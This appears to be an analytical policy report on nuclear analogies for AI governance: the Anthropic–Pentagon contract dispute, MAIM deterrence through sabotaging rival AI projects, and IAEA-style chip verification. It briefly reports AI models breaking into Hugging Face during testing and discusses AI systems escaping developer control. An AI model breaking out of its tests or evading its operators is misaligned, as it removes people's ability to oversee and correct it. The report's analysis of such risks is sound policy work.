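Contractors did much of the work throughout. The University of California ran Los Alamos for more than sixty years. General Electric took over the Hanford plutonium works in 1946, a subsidiary of AT&T ran the Sandia weapons laboratory from 1949, and Procter & Gamble operated the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers assembled warheads, until 1956. Contractors had some bargaining power. When the government wanted DuPont to build a second plutonium complex in 1950, the company asked for and got a letter from Truman saying that national security required it. But companies that assembled warheads did so in government plants, from government plutonium, and never owned the warheads or had any say in where they might be aimed.

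| | Nuclear weapons | Civilian reactors since 1954 | Claude at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Federal government | Mostly private companies, under license | Anthropic |
| Who does the work | Largely contractors | Reactor operators | Anthropic trains the model; contractors and cloud companies help deploy it |
| Who decides on use | The president | The owner, within the license | The military, within the contract |
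| Secrecy | Automatic for weapon designs | Automatic where the information bears on weapons | Chosen by the company, or imposed on particular projects |

Private firms were deeply involved in making the bomb, but the government owned what they made, so terms of use never came up at the Pantex weapons plant. Anthropic owns Claude and licenses it, so the company and the Pentagon had to negotiate those terms. Nuclear reactors are licensed too, but the federal government sets the conditions for their owners, whereas Anthropic was trying to set conditions for the federal government.

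Some nuclear suppliers did limit what their customers could do. In 1965 Canada, which had sold uranium for American and British bombs, announced that it would export uranium only for peaceful purposes. But Canada was a sovereign state, and its government answered to voters for the decision.

### What a listener may conclude

If an AI company's chief executive tells military officers that AI is like a nuclear weapon, the comparison makes the danger vivid but weakens the company's claim to impose limits because of that danger. The officers know that contractors have never had a say in how nuclear weapons are used, and they may reasonably infer that AI companies should not set conditions on the use of AI either.

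Senior officials reached the same conclusion in 2026 without comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. After the appeals court refused to pause the designation in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the commander in chief and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Neither Hegseth's announcement nor Trump's mentioned nuclear weapons. Their argument was about civilian command of the armed forces, and it would apply equally to a company that sold the military trucks. The dispute therefore shows that the nuclear comparison would reinforce what these officials already believed, but it is not evidence that the comparison changed anyone's mind.

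Anthropic accepted the principle and denied that it had broken it. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He said his proposals came from knowledge of how the models behave, including how they fail, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. This is a good answer on autonomous weapons, where the limit depends on reliability and could end when reliability improves, but it is weaker on surveillance, because a model that did the job perfectly would worry Anthropic more.

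OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. In a leaked staff memo, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Some employees of OpenAI and Google nevertheless filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. So did Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, and a group of former secretaries of the armed services. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Security professionals are evidently divided, although someone can oppose the blacklist without thinking a company should be able to overrule military commanders.

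The nuclear precedent doesn't support everything the Pentagon asked for, either. Congress wrote a special law that put atomic weapons in civilian custody and made the government responsible for building and storing them, rather than letting the armed forces use them for "all lawful purposes" under existing law. Hegseth wanted freedom to use a product that a private company would continue to own, train and improve. An officer who took the comparison seriously would consider a contract clause inadequate and favor public ownership, or at least a statute on military AI.

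People who want limits on military AI can make better use of the history by asking Congress to write the limits into law, as it did in 1946, instead of leaving them to a supplier's terms of service. An official who resents a corporate veto has no similar complaint against a statute. But legislation is slow. Congress took almost a year after Hiroshima to pass the 1946 Act, and Anthropic wanted the restrictions in force while Claude was already in military use.

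The history also shows how disagreement over policy can turn into distrust. In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired the scientific advisers who recommended against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman overruled them, as he was entitled to do. In 1954 a security board found Oppenheimer loyal but advised against renewing his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission then revoked it, citing his character and associations. In 2022 the energy secretary voided that decision because the process had been flawed. Lin thought officials had made a similar slide in 2026, while the appeals court saw only a buyer and a seller who could not agree.

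The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about who may give Claude orders. The outcome would not settle whether anyone can control the AI itself, because a victory for either side would not make Claude more likely to follow orders.

### Sole authority and the power to release

Gibbons also addresses private power, likening the heads of AI companies, such as Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI, to a president with launch authority. The president can order a launch from anywhere on Earth without anyone else's agreement. An aide carries the equipment, and the president carries a card that proves his or her identity.

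The comparison holds for the concentration of power, since in both cases many people depend on one person's judgment and the public has little chance to object beforehand. Members of Congress have proposed bills to bar presidents from deciding alone to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed states involve more than one person in the decision. An AI company could similarly require a second approval, perhaps from a safety officer whom the chief executive cannot dismiss.

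The AI problem is worse in one respect because it involves more decision-makers. The United States has one president, but several companies build frontier models, and the least cautious of them may determine the risks the world faces. If five chief executives each had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Requiring a second approval at one company would do little to reduce the risk from the other four.

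Moving the decision to the government would not necessarily spread the power. If a defense secretary could force a company to hand over a model without conditions, one official would hold authority that several executives hold now. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seizing a veto, and Anthropic accused him of unchecked power. Gibbons's worry about single individuals applies to both.

The comparison is much weaker on speed. A president warned of incoming missiles might have only minutes to decide, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. A company can test a model for weeks, offer it first to a few customers and withdraw it if something goes wrong. It cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download, copy and modify the trained parameters. Releasing one is as irreversible as launching a missile, but the company does not have to decide within minutes.

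Presidents and AI executives also differ in their legal authority. A president's authority comes from an elected office, and officers have a duty to refuse a clearly illegal order. AI executives have no legal mandate to decide what AI the world should have. They can release powerful models mainly because no law stops them, and their boards can overrule or dismiss them. Their power is therefore easier to limit: Congress could require a license for the most capable models through ordinary legislation, whereas a bill restricting a president's use of nuclear weapons faces arguments about the constitutional powers of the commander in chief.

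Harm from AI also takes more steps when it depends on a malicious user, which gives police, software engineers and public health agencies chances to intervene. They can do little about a warhead in flight. Loss of control would remove some of those steps, because the system could cause harm without a malicious user and perhaps without being released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested at the time, so requiring a second signature on the release decision would not have stopped them.

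## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence applied to AI projects

Rules that bind one company or country don't apply to a rival government's AI project. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed restraining such projects with threats of sabotage, a scheme it called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks's center had published the extinction statement two years earlier, Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google who had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, and Alexandr Wang then ran the Pentagon contractor Scale AI. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which each superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear first strike. The strategy also includes nonproliferation measures and efforts to stay competitive, but most of the debate has been about deterrence.

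### How the threat would restrain everyone

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a government that learns a rival is close to building superintelligence has a reason to stop the project whether or not the rival would keep control of the system. If the rival keeps control, it may gain weapons nobody else can match, perhaps including missile defenses good enough to cancel out other countries' nuclear forces. If it loses control, every country is in danger.

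Hendrycks and his co-authors think a government also has the means to stop a rival's AI project. The companies that train frontier models guard their secrets poorly, and their data centers are enormous, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. A government could first spy on a project, then covertly corrupt a training run, then openly attack the computers or their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the site. Beyond that, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. If every government expects its rivals to escalate this way, none will make a bid for dominance, so no attack will be needed.

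"Superintelligence Strategy" warns most strongly about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Progress might then be fast enough to make a lead of a few months unbeatable. People would also supervise very little of the work, so the risk of losing control would be high.

Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, because their projects are exposed and rivals have a motive to attack them. To make that situation less dangerous, they recommend that governments get better at observing and sabotaging rival projects, tell one another which provocations would bring which response, and build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also advise against fortifying those sites in ways that rivals would read as a drastic escalation. They say inspections by agreement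 could come later.

The description is less convincing than the recommendations. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, doubts that either the United States or China sees things this way yet. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as building the best model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were more cautious in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that the world "may soon enter" this situation.

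### Closer to bombing a reactor

Nuclear deterrence lets a rival keep its weapons but threatens to punish their use. MAIM would stop a rival from acquiring a capability, so its closest nuclear parallel is an air raid on a reactor. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They liken MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program, call the parallel with MAD a teaching device, and object to judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation.

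That is a fair defense, but it means a nuclear audience should consult the history of preventive attacks. MAD is reputed to have kept the peace, while preventive attacks have a much more mixed record. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein then started a larger, more secret program. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so years of threats and sabotage had evidently not persuaded Iran to give up. Syria is a better example for MAIM's supporters, since it never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

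None of those countries had nuclear weapons. A closer precedent for a contest between the United States and China dates from the early 1960s, when American officials considered crippling China's bomb program before it produced a weapon. President Kennedy had an envoy sound out the Soviet leadership, which was not interested. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Since the United States held back when China was weaker and had no bomb, it is hard to be confident that either country would now strike a rival that has hundreds.

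Hendrycks and Khoja would say that delay is enough. They want MAIM to hold for some years, until governments can reach an agreement they can verify.

### Recognizing the danger in time

Everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, and a rule against it needs little interpretation. A threat against AI projects requires some point at which a project becomes intolerable. Iskander Rehman, in his Modern War Institute essay, shares Panda's worry that governments might not notice when a project reached that point, especially if superintelligence doesn't resemble human intelligence. Mazarr thinks there may be no such point, because AI will probably improve in many small steps and much faster in some fields than in others.

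Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they have named a threshold, the intelligence recursion. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years under most projections. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

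The grid is not a very close parallel, though, because a government that blacks out a continent knows it has done something extreme. An AI company hands research over to its models gradually, for ordinary commercial reasons, and its managers may sincerely disagree with a foreign intelligence service about whether people are still running the research.

Even a clear threshold is useless if rivals cannot see when someone crosses it. Rehman expects the first superintelligence to leave nothing like the radioactive traces that revealed the first Soviet bomb. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why AI projects are hard to monitor. Spies can count chips and data centers, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model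 built with far less infrastructure than its American rivals used. A foreign government monitoring the United States would have to watch at least a dozen laboratories that develop frontier models, several of them at more than one site. If China stockpiled chips, they might be for superintelligence or for a national cloud service. Spying to monitor a project also looks much like spying to steal it, so closer observation could make relations worse.

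Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but mistakes about a rival's progress are more dangerous once governments have promised to attack in response to that progress. A better reply is that fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

### When would the threat work?

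A rival also has to believe that an attack would succeed. In an early RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) judged that the threat was not credible. As Mazarr later summarized their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker would need to hit far fewer targets, because the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

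Cutting a data center's power may be harder than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether American authorities could shut down a dangerous AI system inside the United States, describes two recent events in which data centers lost grid power and kept running on backup power. A foreign attacker could also target the generators, but that would take a larger and more visible operation.

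An illustrative calculation shows how doubts about detection and doubts about sabotage combine. Suppose a state gains 50 if its project succeeds and loses 30 if a rival sabotages it. Staying out of the race is worth zero, and a project that nobody stops always succeeds. Let *p* be the chance that the rival detects the project in time and *q* the chance that its sabotage then works. The expected value of going ahead is

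50 × (1 − *pq*) − 30 × *pq* = 50 − 80*pq*.

This is negative, and the threat deters, only if *pq* exceeds 50/80, or 0.625. If sabotage works 60% of the time, even certain detection is not enough. If it works 90% of the time, the chance of detection must exceed about 69%.

False alarms make restraint less valuable, so deterrence requires a higher probability of detection. A rival may attack a state that has held back, mistaking an ordinary data center for a bid for dominance. If that happens with probability *f*, the value of restraint falls from zero to −30*fq*, and the probability of detection must exceed 0.625/*q* + 0.375*f*. A 20% chance of wrongful attack raises the detection needed from 69% to 77%.

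| Assumption | Sabotage works | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms | 60% | Impossible |
| No false alarms | 90% | 69% |
| A restrained state has a 20% chance of a mistaken attack | 90% | 77% |
| Staying out costs 20, because a rival may win | 90% | 97% |
| Sabotage costs the state nothing beyond the project itself | 90% | Impossible |

The last two cases matter most in the debate. Leaders who believe a rival will build superintelligence if they don't will be very hard to deter, so the scheme works much better when each side trusts that the threat is restraining the other. The final row reflects an objection from Rehman and colleagues that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it might as well try. To deter such a state, the attacker has to threaten more than the project, which means escalating further.

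Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping everyone. They argue that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down. The state might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their worst threats to an intelligence recursion. This is plausible, but slower or safer projects are a more modest benefit than the "assured malfunction" in the scheme's name.

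The attacker also has a false-alarm problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that intelligence agencies would catch 80% of real bids but would also raise the alarm in 10% of years without one. Real bids would then trigger alarms in 4% of years and false alarms would occur in 9.5%, so about 70% of alarms would be false. These numbers are invented too, but when an event is rare, even a good detector's alarms are usually false. A president who understood this would hesitate to attack, and rivals would expect that hesitation.

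### After the first attack

Nuclear deterrence depends on attribution, because the victim of an attack has to know whom to punish. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney consider attribution a weakness of MAIM, since cyberattacks are often hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whether or not anyone can say who would do it, which is correct for the threat alone.

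However, MAIM's proponents also say that early, limited attacks can warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A company that blames a failed training run on a software bug won't get the warning. If the company suspects sabotage but its government blames the wrong country, the government may retaliate against an innocent state. Attribution therefore matters for controlling escalation even where it doesn't matter for deterrence.

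Arnold describes a possible crisis in which one side's leaders think their rival believes they are close to superintelligence and is about to attack, so they attack first. The rival's leaders can foresee this. Rehman and colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Private ownership of AI laboratories adds to the confusion. Rehman warns in his essay that an AI company might hack a foreign competitor on its own initiative, and that Washington has never announced which private laboratories an enemy must leave alone. He thinks Washington may have to name some of them publicly.

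Hendrycks and Khoja believe an agreed escalation ladder would calm such a crisis, because each side would know what was coming next and could take smaller steps before large ones. The Cold War offers some support for this, since the superpowers learned to signal limits to each other, though they learned partly by living through crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

The deepest disagreement is over whether AI projects should stay vulnerable to attack. Under MAD each superpower protected its missiles and left its cities exposed, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 kept the cities exposed by limiting missile defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues treat AI projects like the cities, which must stay exposed for threats against them to work, while Mazarr treats them like the missiles. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the Cold War was stable when neither side could gain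 by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike. He proposes that Washington and Beijing promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and harden its own in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

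Resilience is probably the better way to address the fear of a surprise attack on a country's AI industry. But it does not help stop a reckless project, because the same walls and spare generators would protect a laboratory that was about to lose control of its system.

### An AI that nobody can call off

Rehman raises the problem that an advanced AI might outwit the people who made it, which has no nuclear equivalent. Nuclear security depends on controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Deterrence works because leaders can weigh a threat and cancel a project. Once a system has escaped its developers' control, threatening them achieves nothing because they can no longer comply.

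Hendrycks and Khoja treat loss of control as a reason to intervene early. They note that a country that started an intelligence recursion would alarm even its allies, because they would be in danger too. On this point MAIM is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project, because it doesn't assume that whoever builds the technology first will be safe.

Sabotage might also cause the accident it was supposed to prevent. Rehman warns that an adversary who feeds false data to an advanced AI could weaken the safeguards that keep it aligned with its operators' aims. He writes mainly about AI connected to nuclear command, and suggests that nuclear powers might one day declare such interference off limits. The same worry applies to a covert attack on a training run, one of the milder steps on the ladder, because a saboteur trying to break a model could instead produce a capable one that its operators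 can no longer control.

### What a secure second strike would still prevent

MAIM's urgency comes from the belief that the loser of the AI race will be at the winner's mercy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, questioned that belief in a March 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. They argue that the winner can force only so much on the loser as long as the loser can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they can do little to coerce it on matters it cares about.

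To remove those limits, the winner would have to destroy the loser's weapons, disable its command system or shoot down whatever it launched. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with each of these but not guarantee success. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, and one surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Missile trucks can hide under netting or among decoys, so a country with much weaker AI could still protect them at low cost. Missile defense favors the side launching missiles, because decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Disabling the command system might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country. An aggressor would need nearly all of its efforts to succeed at once, with no chance to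 rehearse.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani make an exception for very fast progress. If a country's AI suddenly got much better at analyzing the satellite images and intercepted signals the country already collects, a rival might see no sign of the change and take no countermeasures. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large AI lead could make a disarming strike possible. RAND researcher Edward Geist, however, thinks AI may help deception more than detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. If progress is gradual, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger case, because the defender only has to leave the attacker in doubt.

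If they are right, governments have much less motive for MAIM. A government that can still retaliate has less reason to risk war by attacking a rival's data center, and the rival's nuclear weapons give it a strong reason not to. Submarines don't help with loss of control, however, because the threat of retaliation can't deter an AI system that has no cities to lose.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also don't think the outcome would be comfortable. Governments that feared losing the ability to retaliate after a first strike might build more warheads, drive missile trucks faster or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. Each step would make retaliation more certain and accidents more likely.

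### The record in cyberspace

Strategists have tried to extend deterrence from nuclear weapons to computer networks, with mixed results. Deterrence may have helped prevent the most destructive attacks, as Hendrycks and Khoja say of the American grid, but it did not stop foreign governments from stealing secrets or breaking into infrastructure. In 2018 US Cyber Command adopted a doctrine of persistent engagement, under which it continually disrupts hackers instead of relying on threats to deter them. Winter-Levy adds that states have had little success using cyber operations to coerce nuclear-armed opponents.

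A cyber weapon is hard to display. A country can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it reveals how it would break into a network, the other side will fix the flaw. This is a problem for MAIM because a secret ability to corrupt training runs cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Bombers are easier to show, but a threat to bomb China or the United States over a research project is harder to believe.

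### Who took the proposal up

Defense analysts responded quickly to the proposal. RAND published its commentary on 13 March 2025, within days of the paper's release, and a week later Lawfare, a site read by national security lawyers, interviewed Hendrycks. That September, Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collected papers by specialists on how a race might become unstable. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* broke the argument into three claims and reviewed the reasons to believe each. RAND now has a research project, described in its *Stability*, on preventing a great-power conflict over advanced AI. The nuclear comparison got these analysts to work on the problem, even though several rejected the proposal itself.

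The people who could carry out MAIM appear to have shown much less interest. No American defense official appears to have publicly endorsed it or mentioned it by name. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund has urged policymakers to implement the strategy, but it is the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's own organization. Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring of 2026 that "we absolutely have to stay ahead" in AI (Lee 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). His remark doesn't contradict Hendrycks and colleagues, who also want the United States to stay competitive, but it doesn't cover mutual restraint.

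American officials may plan to sabotage Chinese AI projects, though any such plans would be secret. Mutual vulnerability is harder to sell, because an official who adopted MAIM in full would have to accept that China could and should be able to cripple American projects. Many earlier officials disliked the same feature of MAD. American policy has long included using nuclear weapons to limit the damage an enemy could do, and in 2002 the United States left the treaty that restricted missile defenses.

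## An IAEA for AI: can compliance be checked?

Inspection is a less hostile way than sabotage to stop a foreign AI project. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, by company leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an inspectorate in May 2023, eight days before the extinction statement appeared. It said the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. Other executives and officials have since made the same comparison, but they have not all meant the same thing by it.

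### From OpenAI to the United Nations

The agency that OpenAI described would have authority over any project above a set level of capability or compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply. OpenAI wanted to leave less capable models alone, including everything it sold at the time. The agency could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a company deployed a model. Companies would start complying voluntarily, and governments would follow. This would in effect be a licensing authority with inspectors. The real IAEA is weaker, since its safety standards for nuclear power are mostly advisory and it cannot tell a state to run fewer reactors.

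António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea of an IAEA-like body within weeks, as Afina and Lewis noted in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023). He liked the IAEA because it combined scientific knowledge with some regulatory power. But only member states could create such an agency, and they did not. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue for governments, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments talk, but neither can inspect data centers.

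Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at first wanted international bodies focused on research, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. His models were CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. By 2024 he was calling a CERN for AI the "best path for the final few years" before artificial general intelligence, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). He has also favored a regulator like the IAEA, with tests for traits such as deception.

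In July 2026 Hassabis instead proposed a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers. The body could order a pause, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The US government had just used an export order to freeze Anthropic's best models overnight and had no established procedure for releasing them, so both men had a domestic problem to solve. China would have little reason to admit inspectors from a US-led body.

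At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he drew a comparison with civilian nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, telling the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because someone holds their makers to account, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) records.

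So Guterres was asking mainly for common standards and tests. Testing a model for danger is not verification in the arms-control sense, because states have not yet promised anything that could be checked. The United States may not be eager to make such a promise. In September, Donald Trump had AI executives sign an agreement that relied mostly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

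### How safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons begins by declaring all its nuclear material, the places where it keeps that material and the layout of its facilities. Even a false declaration helps, because a government that has to lie in detail may contradict itself. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an example from Syria. The government said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel destroyed a building that the IAEA later judged "very likely" to have been a reactor.

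The agency then keeps an account of the nuclear material at each site. Inspectors take the opening inventory, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they find. The figures never match exactly for powders and liquids. A large reprocessing plant may handle eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% comes to 80 kilograms, and the agency assumes that eight kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

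Inspectors cannot measure everything on every visit, so they put seals on containers and leave cameras running. If nobody has broken the seal or appeared in the footage, inspectors can rely on the last count. In 2019 and 2020 the agency checked about 25,000 seals a year and made about 2,900 inspections. On site, inspectors count items, weigh a random sample and take radiation readings. They sometimes come at short notice so that the operator has no time to hide anything.

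Inspectors may also take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a cloth and sending the cloth to a laboratory. The laboratory can find particles too small to see and work out how enriched the uranium in them is. If a plant claims to make only reactor fuel, its operator would have to explain any weapons-grade dust on its walls.

For decades inspectors mostly checked the places that a state had declared. Iraq exploited this by working on a bomb in buildings next to the ones they visited, and other governments learned how close it had come only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that widens what states must report and helps inspectors look for undeclared activity, as VCDNP's *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* explains. A state that accepts a protocol lets inspectors ask to visit almost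 any location. Resolving suspicions still takes time. In 2021, 132 states had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, and the agency was still evaluating 60 of them for undeclared material or activities.

If the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the matter to the Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

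### Counting chips

Suppose a data center starts the year with 100,000 AI chips, receives 10,000 and ships out 2,000. It should now hold

100,000 + 10,000 − 2,000 = 108,000.

Suppose an operator should have 108,000 chips, but inspectors count 107,500. The operator may have thrown away 500 broken chips without recording it, or someone may have sold them. This discrepancy is easier to investigate than a shortfall of plutonium, which could be explained by residue in the pipes. Chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so inspectors can ask to see particular ones.

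Nor do inspectors need to count every chip. If *M* of the *N* chips on the books are missing and inspectors ask to see *n* of them at random, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is about

1 − (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ.

If 500 of 108,000 chips are missing, inspectors need about 500 requests for a 90% chance of detecting the diversion. If 5,000 are missing, they need only 49. Large diversions therefore take few requests to detect, which is encouraging if training a dangerous model takes many chips. The method fails if the operator can predict which chips inspectors will choose, or can forge the serial numbers.

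Suppose the operator then finds the 500 chips in a storeroom and the books balance. The inspectors know where all the chips are, but not what they have computed. The same chips could have spent the year forecasting the weather, answering customers' questions or training a model to break into power grids. Nuclear inspectors have less of this problem, because a government has to take plutonium out of the store to put it in a bomb, so a full store is good evidence that it hasn't done so. A chip can do forbidden work without leaving its rack, and the work leaves no residue that inspectors could pick up with a cloth.

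The count may even direct attention to the smaller danger. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and an agreement bans unreported training runs of 10²⁶ operations, a reporting threshold in a 2023 American executive order that Trump later revoked. The 500 missing chips would need almost 16 years to finish such a run, while the 107,500 that the inspectors counted could finish it in 27 days, possibly between two inspections.

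Inspectors would need a record of the computing itself to learn what the chips did. Yonadav Shavit, on whose technical work Baker relies, proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and inspectors could repeat parts of the run to check that the logged training produces the snapshots. But the log might contain commercial or military secrets, so the method would have to let inspectors check it without learning much from it.

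Even an accurate log would not show whether the finished model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this with a problem that inspectors solved under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector. No instrument gives a comparable reading for a trained model. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept.

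| Nuclear safeguard | Possible version for AI chips | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Owners report each chip's type, location and serial number | Chips that nobody reports |
| Accounting and inspection | Inspectors ask to see a random sample | What the chips computed |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras in data centers and checks for tampering | Forbidden work by a remote customer |
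| Environmental sampling | No close equivalent, though satellite images and purchase records give clues | A small or well-disguised site |
| Additional Protocol | Inspections of suspicious sites that nobody has declared | A model that someone has already copied elsewhere |
| Referral | A report to the Security Council or a new body | Nothing, but a permanent member could veto any response |

### Which of the agency's tools carry over

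Most arguments about an IAEA for AI concern the institution as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) deliberately takes no side in them and examines the agency's methods one at a time. It lists 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate a state's nuclear program, sorted by whether the information comes from the state, the agency's own inspections, or elsewhere, such as news reports. For each tool, Krawec looks for one counterpart in AI model development and another in computing hardware, then assesses how hard each counterpart would be to build, whether several countries would have to cooperate, who would want it, and whether anyone could introduce it within about a year.

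Many of the tools measure nuclear material, so they have no direct use for AI. Among the others, Krawec rates the Open Source Information System as the most promising. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and labels them by country and facility. Analysts then correct the labels, which takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could, without needing permission from any government or company, build a public equivalent that tracked new models, patents and chip shipments.

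Krawec rates voluntary reporting as middling. Some states report more to the IAEA than they must, such as their trade in uranium ore concentrate. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add incident reports or detailed results from attempts to make the model misbehave. They might do this to avoid stricter laws, but they could stop at any time.

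The physical inventory listing, an itemized account of everything at a site, gets the lowest rating. A data center's listing would cover chips, memory, networking equipment and even cooling systems, and would go confidentially to a central authority. Krawec thinks the idea is sound, but no such authority exists and nobody else can make companies comply.

These ratings measure how easily someone could start using a tool, not how much cheating it would catch. An open database depends on what developers reveal or fail to hide, and a voluntary report depends on what they choose to tell. A dishonest company would most want to avoid the inventory. Combining sources, as Krawec advises, is better than using any one tool alone, since the barite story came out of comparing a government's explanation with someone else's paperwork.

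### Baker's qualified optimism

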